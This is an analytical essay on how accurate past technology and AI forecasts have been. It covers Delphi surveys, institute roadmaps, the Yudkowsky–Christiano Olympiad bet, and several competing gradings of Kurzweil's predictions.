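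This success is hard to interpret. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same innovations were, so there is no fair baseline. Kahn and Wiener also expected every item on the list to happen, so we can't tell from their hit rate whether they could distinguish likely innovations from unlikely ones. Almost any optimist would have done well in a field that moved as fast as electronics. Kay argues that someone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have overestimated change in almost every area and underestimated it only in electronics.

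The 80% success rate is also weak evidence about AI forecasting, because most of the successes needed only cheaper and better-connected computers. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely possibilities, for which they would bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser translates this into a probability somewhere between 17% and 83%. That range is so wide that the absence of true AI by 2000 barely tests their judgment, since a forecast of 17% would have scored a good 0.03 and one of 83% a poor 0.69.

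### Japan's repeated surveys

Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since the early 1970s. Each survey asks experts about topics up to 30 years ahead, and later surveys check which earlier topics have been achieved. Most institutions leave this checking to outsiders, if anyone does it at all. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute IFENG, reports how the topics in each of the first five surveys had turned out about 20 years later.

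| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The commonly quoted hit rate of about 70% includes partly realised topics. The fifth survey's rate is 68% with those topics and 10% without them. Whether they are included affects the rate more than any difference between the surveys. IFENG does not say who judged the topics or what counted as partly realised.

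The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but the topics also changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the experts were getting worse. In the first survey, 24% of topics were forecast for the near future, compared with less than 2% in the fifth, so after 20 years many more of the first survey's topics had had time to happen. The later surveys also asked more often how widely people would use a technology, rather than whether anyone could build it. IFENG explains that such topics depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so they are often rated "partly realised".

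These rates also don't show whether the experts got the dates right. In the 1989 check, a topic forecast for 1985 but achieved in 1989 would count as a success, and one forecast for 1995 would count as a failure if it had not yet been achieved. A better check would compare each topic's forecast date with the date it was achieved. The rates combine all fields, so they don't show how forecasts about information technology or AI turned out.

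Repeated rounds made the respondents agree more, as they had at RAND. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, a study from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), found that repetition narrowed the spread of predicted dates for about half of the topics. For about a fifth of topics, it made the experts less optimistic, moving the predicted date two or three years later. Only the outcomes can show whether the revised dates were more accurate.

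### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at when people expected human-level AI. They used 257 statements about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Some forecasters gave a range of years or a probability, so Armstrong and Sotala had to use their own judgment to reduce each prediction to a single year.

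Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years away each forecaster had placed human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that they could not distinguish expert predictions from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

Forecasters may favor this distance because it makes a prediction exciting but not testable soon. But the pattern alone can't show that a current prediction is wrong. If human-level AI arrives, someone who said "in 20 years" 20 years beforehand will have been right, even if many people said the same thing decades too early. Armstrong and Sotala showed that the predictions did not look well informed, but that is not a measure of their accuracy.

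The comparison between experts and non-experts was also faulty. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reported that it rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In a corrected version of the dataset, AI Impacts found that people working specifically on human-level AI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did, but this doesn't show that either group was more accurate. An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found that Americans with expertise in a technology predicted its future no better than others did.

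Another problem is that the dataset consists of statements people chose to make in public and somebody later found. A researcher who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to announce a date than one who expects it in a century or has no idea, and bold predictions are more likely to be repeated. AI Impacts found that people in the dataset predicted earlier dates than similar people did in surveys. Famous predictions may therefore make the field seem more optimistic than it was.

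The best-known early forecast is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forecast was specific enough to test, and by 1985 it had proved wrong. RAND's automation panel had been far more cautious a year or two before Simon's forecast, giving a median date of 2030 for computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel was answering a different and probably harder question, and it was not a survey of AI researchers, so its answers aren't evidence of what Simon's colleagues believed. They do show that other people who thought seriously about automation in the 1960s expected machines to need much longer, or never to get there.

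## What testable forecasts did the Foresight Institute, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute leave?

The Foresight Institute, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute wanted to prepare the world for technologies they considered powerful and dangerous. Dates appear in their work mostly in support of that aim, whereas RAND set out to collect them. Many of the three institutes' dates came from a founder or an employee speaking personally, so not all of them count as forecasts by the institute.

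### The Foresight Institute

K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986. Its main subject was molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects from individual molecules, with every atom in a planned position. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Peterson's testimony to the US Congress as Foresight's president, describes the institute's purpose as maximizing the technology's benefits and minimizing its problems. Foresight is a useful comparison for the two institutes that worked on AI because it also argued for taking a distant technology seriously, and more of the dates it forecast have passed.

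Elon University's database of old predictions includes a dated forecast that Drexler made in *Wired* magazine in 1993, which was his own rather than Foresight's. He wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to the size of molecules and a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. The fastest supercomputer in mid-1993 performed about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would have outperformed the fastest supercomputer of 2015. A good phone in 2015 managed a few hundred billion calculations a second, so the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100,000.

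Peterson's testimony comes closer to a forecast by the institute. She told Congress that a fast-moving, well-funded project could achieve molecular manufacturing in 10 to 15 years (between 2013 and 2018), but did not say whose estimate this was. She also acknowledged that such a project could not get funding while experts disagreed about whether the technology was feasible. No government started one, so nobody can tell whether her forecast was right. The Foresight Institute also passed on to its readers a similarly conditional estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, that nanofactories could take 20 years and about a billion dollars.

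Foresight didn't claim to know when molecular manufacturing would arrive. When a professor of communication estimated that it was at least 50 years away, a writer signing as "CP" replied in the Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* that his figure was a guess, like everyone else's. Ted Waitt, one of Foresight's funders, complained that nanotechnology had "continued to be twenty years away for the past twenty years", according to *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005). Armstrong and Sotala later found much the same pattern in predictions of human-level AI.

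### A prize with criteria but no date

Foresight wrote its most precise criteria for a prize. The Feynman Grand Prize offers $250,000 to the first team to build two devices, a tiny robotic arm and a tiny computer that adds numbers. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list the rules:

- The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometers wide, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. It must position itself to within 0.1 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom, and make at least 1,000 accurate movements a second for a full minute.
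- The adder must fit inside a 50-nanometer cube and correctly add any two 8-bit binary numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. It has to display the answer as a pattern of raised bumps on an atomically precise surface.
- The team must supply at least 32 copies of each device for judges to examine and destroy.

Few of the AI forecasts in the previous sections described an event as exactly as the Feynman Grand Prize did. *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (Hal, 1996), a newsgroup post, had given the same sizes and number of copies eight years earlier. But the prize had no deadline or probability attached, so it isn't a forecast. Foresight could have made it one by adding a sentence such as "we see a 50% chance that somebody will win by 2015".

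In October 2004 Scott Mize, then Foresight's president, said that nobody had come close to winning the Feynman Grand Prize (Semiconductor Digest, *Diamandis to chair Feynman Grand Prize committee*, 2004). The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* still lists it as unclaimed. This is decent evidence that nobody has built the devices the prize requires. Mize thought the sum had become too small to attract much interest, but a team that had built them would have been famous even without the money.

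Foresight also gives smaller annual prizes to researchers, and points out that two winners later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. David Baker won Foresight's prize in 2004 and the Nobel in 2024, and Fraser Stoddart won them in 2007 and 2016. This suggests the judges could recognize important chemistry early, though a fair test would compare all of Foresight's winners with similar chemists it passed over. The prizes provide little evidence that the judges could predict when molecular manufacturing would arrive.

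### The 2007 roadmap

The Foresight Institute's most detailed dates appear in *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap it produced with the research organization Battelle while it was called the Foresight Nanotech Institute. The roadmap sets out a series of capability levels and estimates how many years after 2007 each would take. More than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders contributed, according to the institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (2008).

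| Level | Expected years | Expected capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Arrays of microscope tips build layered crystals. DNA, proteins and other parts assemble themselves into frameworks of about 10 million atoms. | Partly happened. Researchers assembled DNA structures larger than this by 2017, but tip arrays did not become a way of building layered crystals. |
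| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Artificial molecular machines build polymers, and a laboratory can make about a gram of complex product at a time. | Did not happen by 2022. A molecular machine built in 2013 could join only a few amino acids. |
| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Molecular machines build solid objects from many engineering materials. | Not yet due. |
| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of such machines make products as complex as the large-scale products of 2007. | Not yet due. |

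One of the two levels whose date ranges have ended partly succeeded, and the other failed. Level 2 now looks unlikely to arrive on time because it depends on more advanced machines than Level 1. About a decade after work on the roadmap began, Foresight Institute's *Science and technology roadmaps for nanotechnology* acknowledged that even the first generation of atomically precise manufacturing did not exist. An outside review, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, also describes atomically precise manufacturing as a proposed technology.

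The contributors gave ranges without probabilities, so nobody can tell how badly they misjudged Level 1. They warned that they could draw only limited conclusions about development times without concrete designs. A notice at the front attributes the projections to individual authors rather than their organizations, so even the roadmap isn't quite a forecast by Foresight.

Other items in the roadmap are harder to judge. The contributors placed "5-nm-scale logic elements" in the first of three undated stages of development. Chipmakers have sold "5-nanometer" chips since 2020, but that name refers to a manufacturing process and no longer describes the size of the transistors. The item could count as a success or a failure, depending on how strictly it is graded. The contributors also thought that keeping up with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would require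 atomic precision, probably within 15 years. By 2022 chipmakers were still adding transistors without it, although more slowly.

### The Singularity Institute and its early date

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By "singularity" he meant the creation of minds more intelligent than humans. The institute originally intended to build such a mind itself, but later turned to research on keeping superhuman AI safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

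In 2001 the Singularity Institute published its best guess that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Around 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, a few years sooner than Drexler expected. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, highlighted both claims in a 2022 essay about how far people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI.

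Both claims were wrong. The institute built no such AI, and by 2020 nobody else had either. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the claims, and he later told readers to treat what he had written up to about 2002 as obsolete, so these dates are poor evidence of how he reasons now. The 2001 date still belongs in the institute's record, because the institute published it as its own and asked for donations to pursue the plan behind it.

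After this the institute became much more reluctant to name years. Around 2009 it released The Uncertain Future, an online tool that asked visitors for their own probabilities on questions such as how fast computing power would grow, how much computing human-level AI would need, and whether a disaster would halt research. The tool combined the answers into a probability that human-level AI would exist by each future year, and let visitors see which answers affected the result most. Because the results depended on each visitor's answers, the tool left no forecast by the institute that anyone could score.

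MIRI's researchers also explained why they avoided dates. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, argued in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even inventors had misjudged how close they were to success. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903. In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that his behavior implied a median date well before 2050, but he was reluctant to be more exact because he worried that thinking about such dates was bad for people's mental health.

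These are reasonable grounds for wide uncertainty, but forecasters can still express wide uncertainty as probabilities. Someone who can't rule out either 30 years or 100 can give a 20% chance by one year and a 70% chance by another, and readers could eventually use those numbers to help judge whether the uncertainty was reasonable.

Yudkowsky accepted one bet on the subject with a deadline. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet is weak evidence of how likely he thought that outcome was, because $100 invested for almost 13 years at a good rate of return might nearly double.

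### Yudkowsky and Christiano on Olympiad mathematics

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecast came out of an argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with visible economic effects along the way, while Yudkowsky thought large advances could come suddenly. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students from around the world.

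*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would achieve a gold-medal score under the contest's time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, because Yudkowsky had not raised it when invited to.

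In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached a gold-medal score by solving five of that year's six problems. Yudkowsky therefore did better, but both men had considered the event unlikely:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 1.83 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 |

Some people at the time thought gold more likely. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. A third had just placed a bet that moved a new prediction market on the question from 58% down to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36, far better than either man's score, although the market had few traders and behaved oddly at first. But most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament thought gold as unlikely as Christiano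 did.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should count. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his own, a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. When a commenter objected that doubling was far too much, Christiano largely agreed, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

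He also doubted that the outcome would reveal much about their larger disagreement. Olympiad results showed almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in automated mathematics, so a jump would not have contradicted his view that progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment. But he said in advance, as few forecasters do, how he would change some of his beliefs if an AI won gold. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

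Another uncertainty was how much mathematical ability a gold medal would show. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, warned that a specialized system might win gold by brute force if the problems required little creativity. The systems that succeeded in 2025 were general language models writing proofs in ordinary language, so brute force is a less likely explanation for their success.

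In the same exchange, Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, but substituted problem 3 in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five students had solved. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's system solved it. Christiano was therefore right by his own criteria, though an AI had solved the problem students found hardest in 2024.

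The wording of the main forecast was also slightly unclear. Yudkowsky spoke of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest in July. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked to use the more precise version. The market resolved "yes", and he confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky was speaking for himself, so credit for the forecast belongs to him and not to MIRI. A single question on which two people gave probabilities of 16% and 8% is also very little evidence about whose view of AI is better.

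### The Future of Humanity Institute and brain emulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction. The university closed it in April 2024.

In his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had already estimated that human-level intelligence would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He forecast that, if Moore's law continued, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were right, as the fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 and 10¹⁷ by 2018. He also argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive by about 2033, but he later put the chance of that below 50%.

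The institute itself published hardware dates in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail the model would need, so they calculated the computing power for several levels of detail and the earliest year in which a supercomputer costing $1 million could provide it. Three of these were:

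| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year for a $1 million supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send electrical spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Detailed electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2033 |
| The chemistry of the cells as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Only the 2019 date has passed, and it was far too early. In 2022 Frontier, a US supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first to exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second in the standard test. Sandberg and Bostrom had extrapolated a trend in which supercomputer performance for a given price roughly doubled every year, but the trend slowed. They also gave more cautious dates based on ordinary computers, whose performance had grown more slowly, and these moved the 2019 date to the 2040s.

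Bostrom's 1998 dates may have done better partly because they didn't depend on price. Governments could keep building faster machines by spending more on each one. None of these dates predicted when anyone would emulate a brain. Emulation also requires scanning a brain in enough detail and understanding the scan, which faster computers alone can't do.

### The 2012–13 survey of AI researchers

The Future of Humanity Institute's best-known dates came from survey respondents. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. They estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would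 exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The survey used the less demanding definition of HLMI, under which a machine need only match a typical person in most professions.

| Group | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General intelligence conferences | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
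| Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not exist in 2022. This doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen. A 10% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, but a 1% forecast would have scored better and a 30% forecast would still have scored 0.09. All 170 respondents were forecasting the same event, so their answers provide only one test.

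The passing of 2022 should not have changed the later dates much either. Suppose a forecaster held the median views, giving HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Once 2022 had passed without HLMI, the chance by 2040 would fall from 50% to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lay between 2022 and 2040. Evidence about how fast AI was improving would matter far more than this small reduction.

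The later dates will be a better test, but Müller and Bostrom's definition may make the forecasts hard to judge. They admitted that they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions. A machine could do more than half of the professions on a list but not the work that most people do, since many people drive, clean, build or care for others. People assessing the forecasts in 2040 might therefore agree on what machines can do but disagree about whether HLMI exists.

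The sample may have favored early dates. About two thirds of the responses came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, and the conferences on general intelligence attracted people committed to building it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got only three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents had different views. They also excluded "never" answers from the medians. This hardly affects the 10% date, but 16.5% of respondents chose "never" for the 90% date, so 2075 is too early as a median for all respondents.

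### Whether forecasting dates was the purpose

The 2022 forum essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* accused Yudkowsky of claiming to foresee AI progress better than others without a public record to support it. A similar charge applies to the institutes, because over several decades they produced many arguments about the future but few testable forecasts.

Defenders can reply that forecasting dates was not the institutes' job. Foresight and Battelle presented their roadmap as a call for research, and Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, "not to get well-founded predictions". Much of the work at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute concerned what superhuman AI would do if built, and whether people could control it. Such arguments can be important and correct whether the technology arrives in 10 years or 100,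 so dates are a poor way to judge them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the institutes made few forecasts, but not to the complaint that they used dates when it suited them. Peterson used her estimate of 10 to 15 years to argue for starting a fast, closely watched project at once. The Singularity Institute gave its early date with a reminder that progress depended on funding. Müller and Bostrom warned readers not to treat their results as predictions, but concluded that experts considered superintelligence likely within a few decades and possibly bad for humanity, and that this should be "reason enough" to study the risks. They also argued, without relying on a date, that they knew of no compelling reason to expect progress to stop or superintelligence to be good for people. But a date that helps persuade readers or donors should be checked like any other forecast.

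The shortage of forecasts also has a less suspicious cause: people who disagree completely about how AI will end can still expect much the same from the next few years. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem when they tried to fix the shortage. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as companies spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, or the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, and gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But if Yudkowsky was right, the proof would come just before the end of the world, so he could not benefit from winning a bet.

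## Did Singularity University produce testable forecasts, and how accurate was its co-founder?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California in 2008 to teach people about technologies that improve exponentially. It has never been an accredited university. In its early years it charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for ten weeks of graduate studies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. It later became a for-profit company, now called Singularity, which sells courses, events and advice, mostly to executives, and publishes a news site, Singularity Hub.

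Singularity University does not appear to have issued any dated, measurable forecast in its own name. Its speakers and writers have made many predictions, but as individuals. It taught a general theory, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which alone gives no value or date to check. Kurzweil argues that the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially, and that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, the pressure to keep improving produces another, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

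Singularity University's reputation for accuracy rests largely on dated predictions that Kurzweil made in his books. The three books that contain most of his well-known predictions came out in 1990, 1999 and 2005, before the university existed. Diamandis has cited Kurzweil's claim that 86% of his predictions were accurate, and called the rate "stunning".

### Kurzweil's own grades

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world as it would be in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, divided his account of 2009 into 147 predictions and graded them himself:

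| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The 86% combines the first two rows. "Essentially correct" meant that a prediction had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within the next year or two.

His standard for "entirely correct" was also generous. He gave that rating to his prediction that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, though he acknowledged that most US wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. Part of his evidence was Apple's FaceTime, released in June 2010. Some of the other products he cited came from his own companies. He marked none of his 26 predictions about computers as wrong.

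The way he divided the text into predictions also helped his score. He counted one correct prediction for saying that most users would keep documents, music and other files on servers at home and at work, and another for saying that the same servers would hold virtual reality environments. He cited video games as evidence for the second.

Few of Kurzweil's 147 predictions tested his judgment about AI in particular. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among five famous cases of AI prediction, but many of those for 2009 concern phones, schools, warfare or the arts. His clearest success in AI was the prediction, in his 1990 book, that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

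### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of when people expected human-level AI, looked for more independent graders. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false.

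Most of the volunteers graded only some of the statements, so those who graded the most had the most influence on these totals. Armstrong therefore also calculated the results with each volunteer counting equally, which made very little difference. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly and rated 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

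Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. He argued that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because most random descriptions of technology ten years ahead would be wrong. Chance is a weak standard, and one reader suggested a better test, which was to show predictions to non-experts when they are made, ask which they agree with, and see whether Kurzweil does better. Another reader objected that thinking of a prediction is much harder than agreeing with it. Nobody ran the non-expert test in 1999, so there is no fair baseline for Kurzweil's hit rate, just as there is none for Kahn and Wiener's.

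In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to judge only accuracy and to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. He also told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which mattered because Kurzweil had expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely. Someone grading those statements a year later might have called them true because of the pandemic rather than because the technology had improved.

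Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were much less accurate than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

These are shares of grades, not of predictions. A statement that half the volunteers call true and half call false adds equally to both totals, even though the volunteers disagree about it. In *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, Armstrong published the average grade for each statement, where 1 means true and 5 means false. Only 3 of the 105 averages round to 1, while 32 are 4.5 or higher. But a few dissenting grades can keep an average from rounding to 1. If 25 people call a statement true and five call it false, the average is 1.67, which rounds to "weakly true".

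The statement with the best average, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. This looks like a forecast of "no change", though Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 expected technology to bring utopian improvements. The second-best was the less obvious prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption, but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases recorded almost everything they did. Five statements were marked false by every volunteer who graded them. They described virtual reality so convincing that people could touch each other at a distance or mistake a projected person for a real one.

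### A stricter grader

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list, and gave Kurzweil credit for 4 of 59, or 7%. Luu graded predictions mostly as written, so one with two parts failed if either part did, and one that came true several years late counted as wrong. He left out those he thought nobody could judge.

Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% measure different things. Luu graded predictions for several dates, including 2019, and took them from Wikipedia's summaries of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil had written, for example, that most reading would be done on displays, but in the summary this became a prediction that most books would be read on screens. The summary's version is harder to satisfy because much reading consists of messages and web pages. Luu also sometimes denied credit for predictions that were arguably true as written,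 because the world differed so much from Kurzweil's overall vision.

| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
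| Luu | 59 for various dates | 7% | Left out | 93% |

The volunteers' figures are probably the fairest guide to the 2009 predictions, since they cover roughly the same text as Kurzweil's review and do not depend on one person's view of him. But most of Armstrong's own volunteers came from a forum whose readers were unusually interested in AI, and Luu doubted that they would judge well.

Other futurists also did badly in Luu's review. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score. For comparison, he gave the programmer Steve Yegge about 50% for nine predictions about computing from 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan, who bet against Yudkowsky, reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. He won largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic, so his record shows good judgment about which bets to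 accept but is little evidence of an ability to foresee a large change. Luu also chose Yegge and Caplan because he remembered them as accurate, so their results cannot show how well programmers or economists usually forecast.

Luu blamed Kurzweil's errors mainly on his confidence that exponential growth would continue almost everywhere, and on his habit of rounding the evidence upward. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. Luu put the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it had not reached a full year by 2011.

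### Different verdicts on the same prediction

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "cables are disappearing" as computer equipment switched to wireless connections. He marked this correct, pointing out that he had not said they would be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables were still everywhere in 2022. Kurzweil's reading fits the grammar better, but it makes the prediction very easy to satisfy, since any noticeable move to wireless equipment would count.

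Kurzweil and Luu also disagreed about his prediction that eyeglasses with built-in displays would be "used". Kurzweil marked it correct because some US Army units had such displays and a few companies sold them. Luu replied that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. The prediction was close to true when Kurzweil made it if limited use is enough, but wrong if "used" means that ordinary people would wear such glasses.

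A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call a product "common" if people could buy it, regardless of its price or how few people did. This explains some of his most surprising verdicts. For example, he marked his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" as correct because many image sensors had stacked layers. But he also cited a forecast that chips with the newest kind of vertical connection would make up only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

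People also disagreed about how to grade predictions that joined several claims with "and". Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution displays in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He marked this essentially correct, but Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. For 2019, Luu rejected the prediction that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Neural networks were by then the main method in AI, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process similar to natural selection, were not widely used. A reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil deserved credit for the first half, because few people in 1999 would have taken it seriously. However, Luu was again working from a summary, and in the book Kurzweil made the stronger prediction that most computing would be devoted to the two methods.

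Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can give a forecaster an easy success. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be predominantly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one out of two for a sentence whose only interesting claim was wrong. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because a mistake about one technology is counted four times if that technology appears in four statements.

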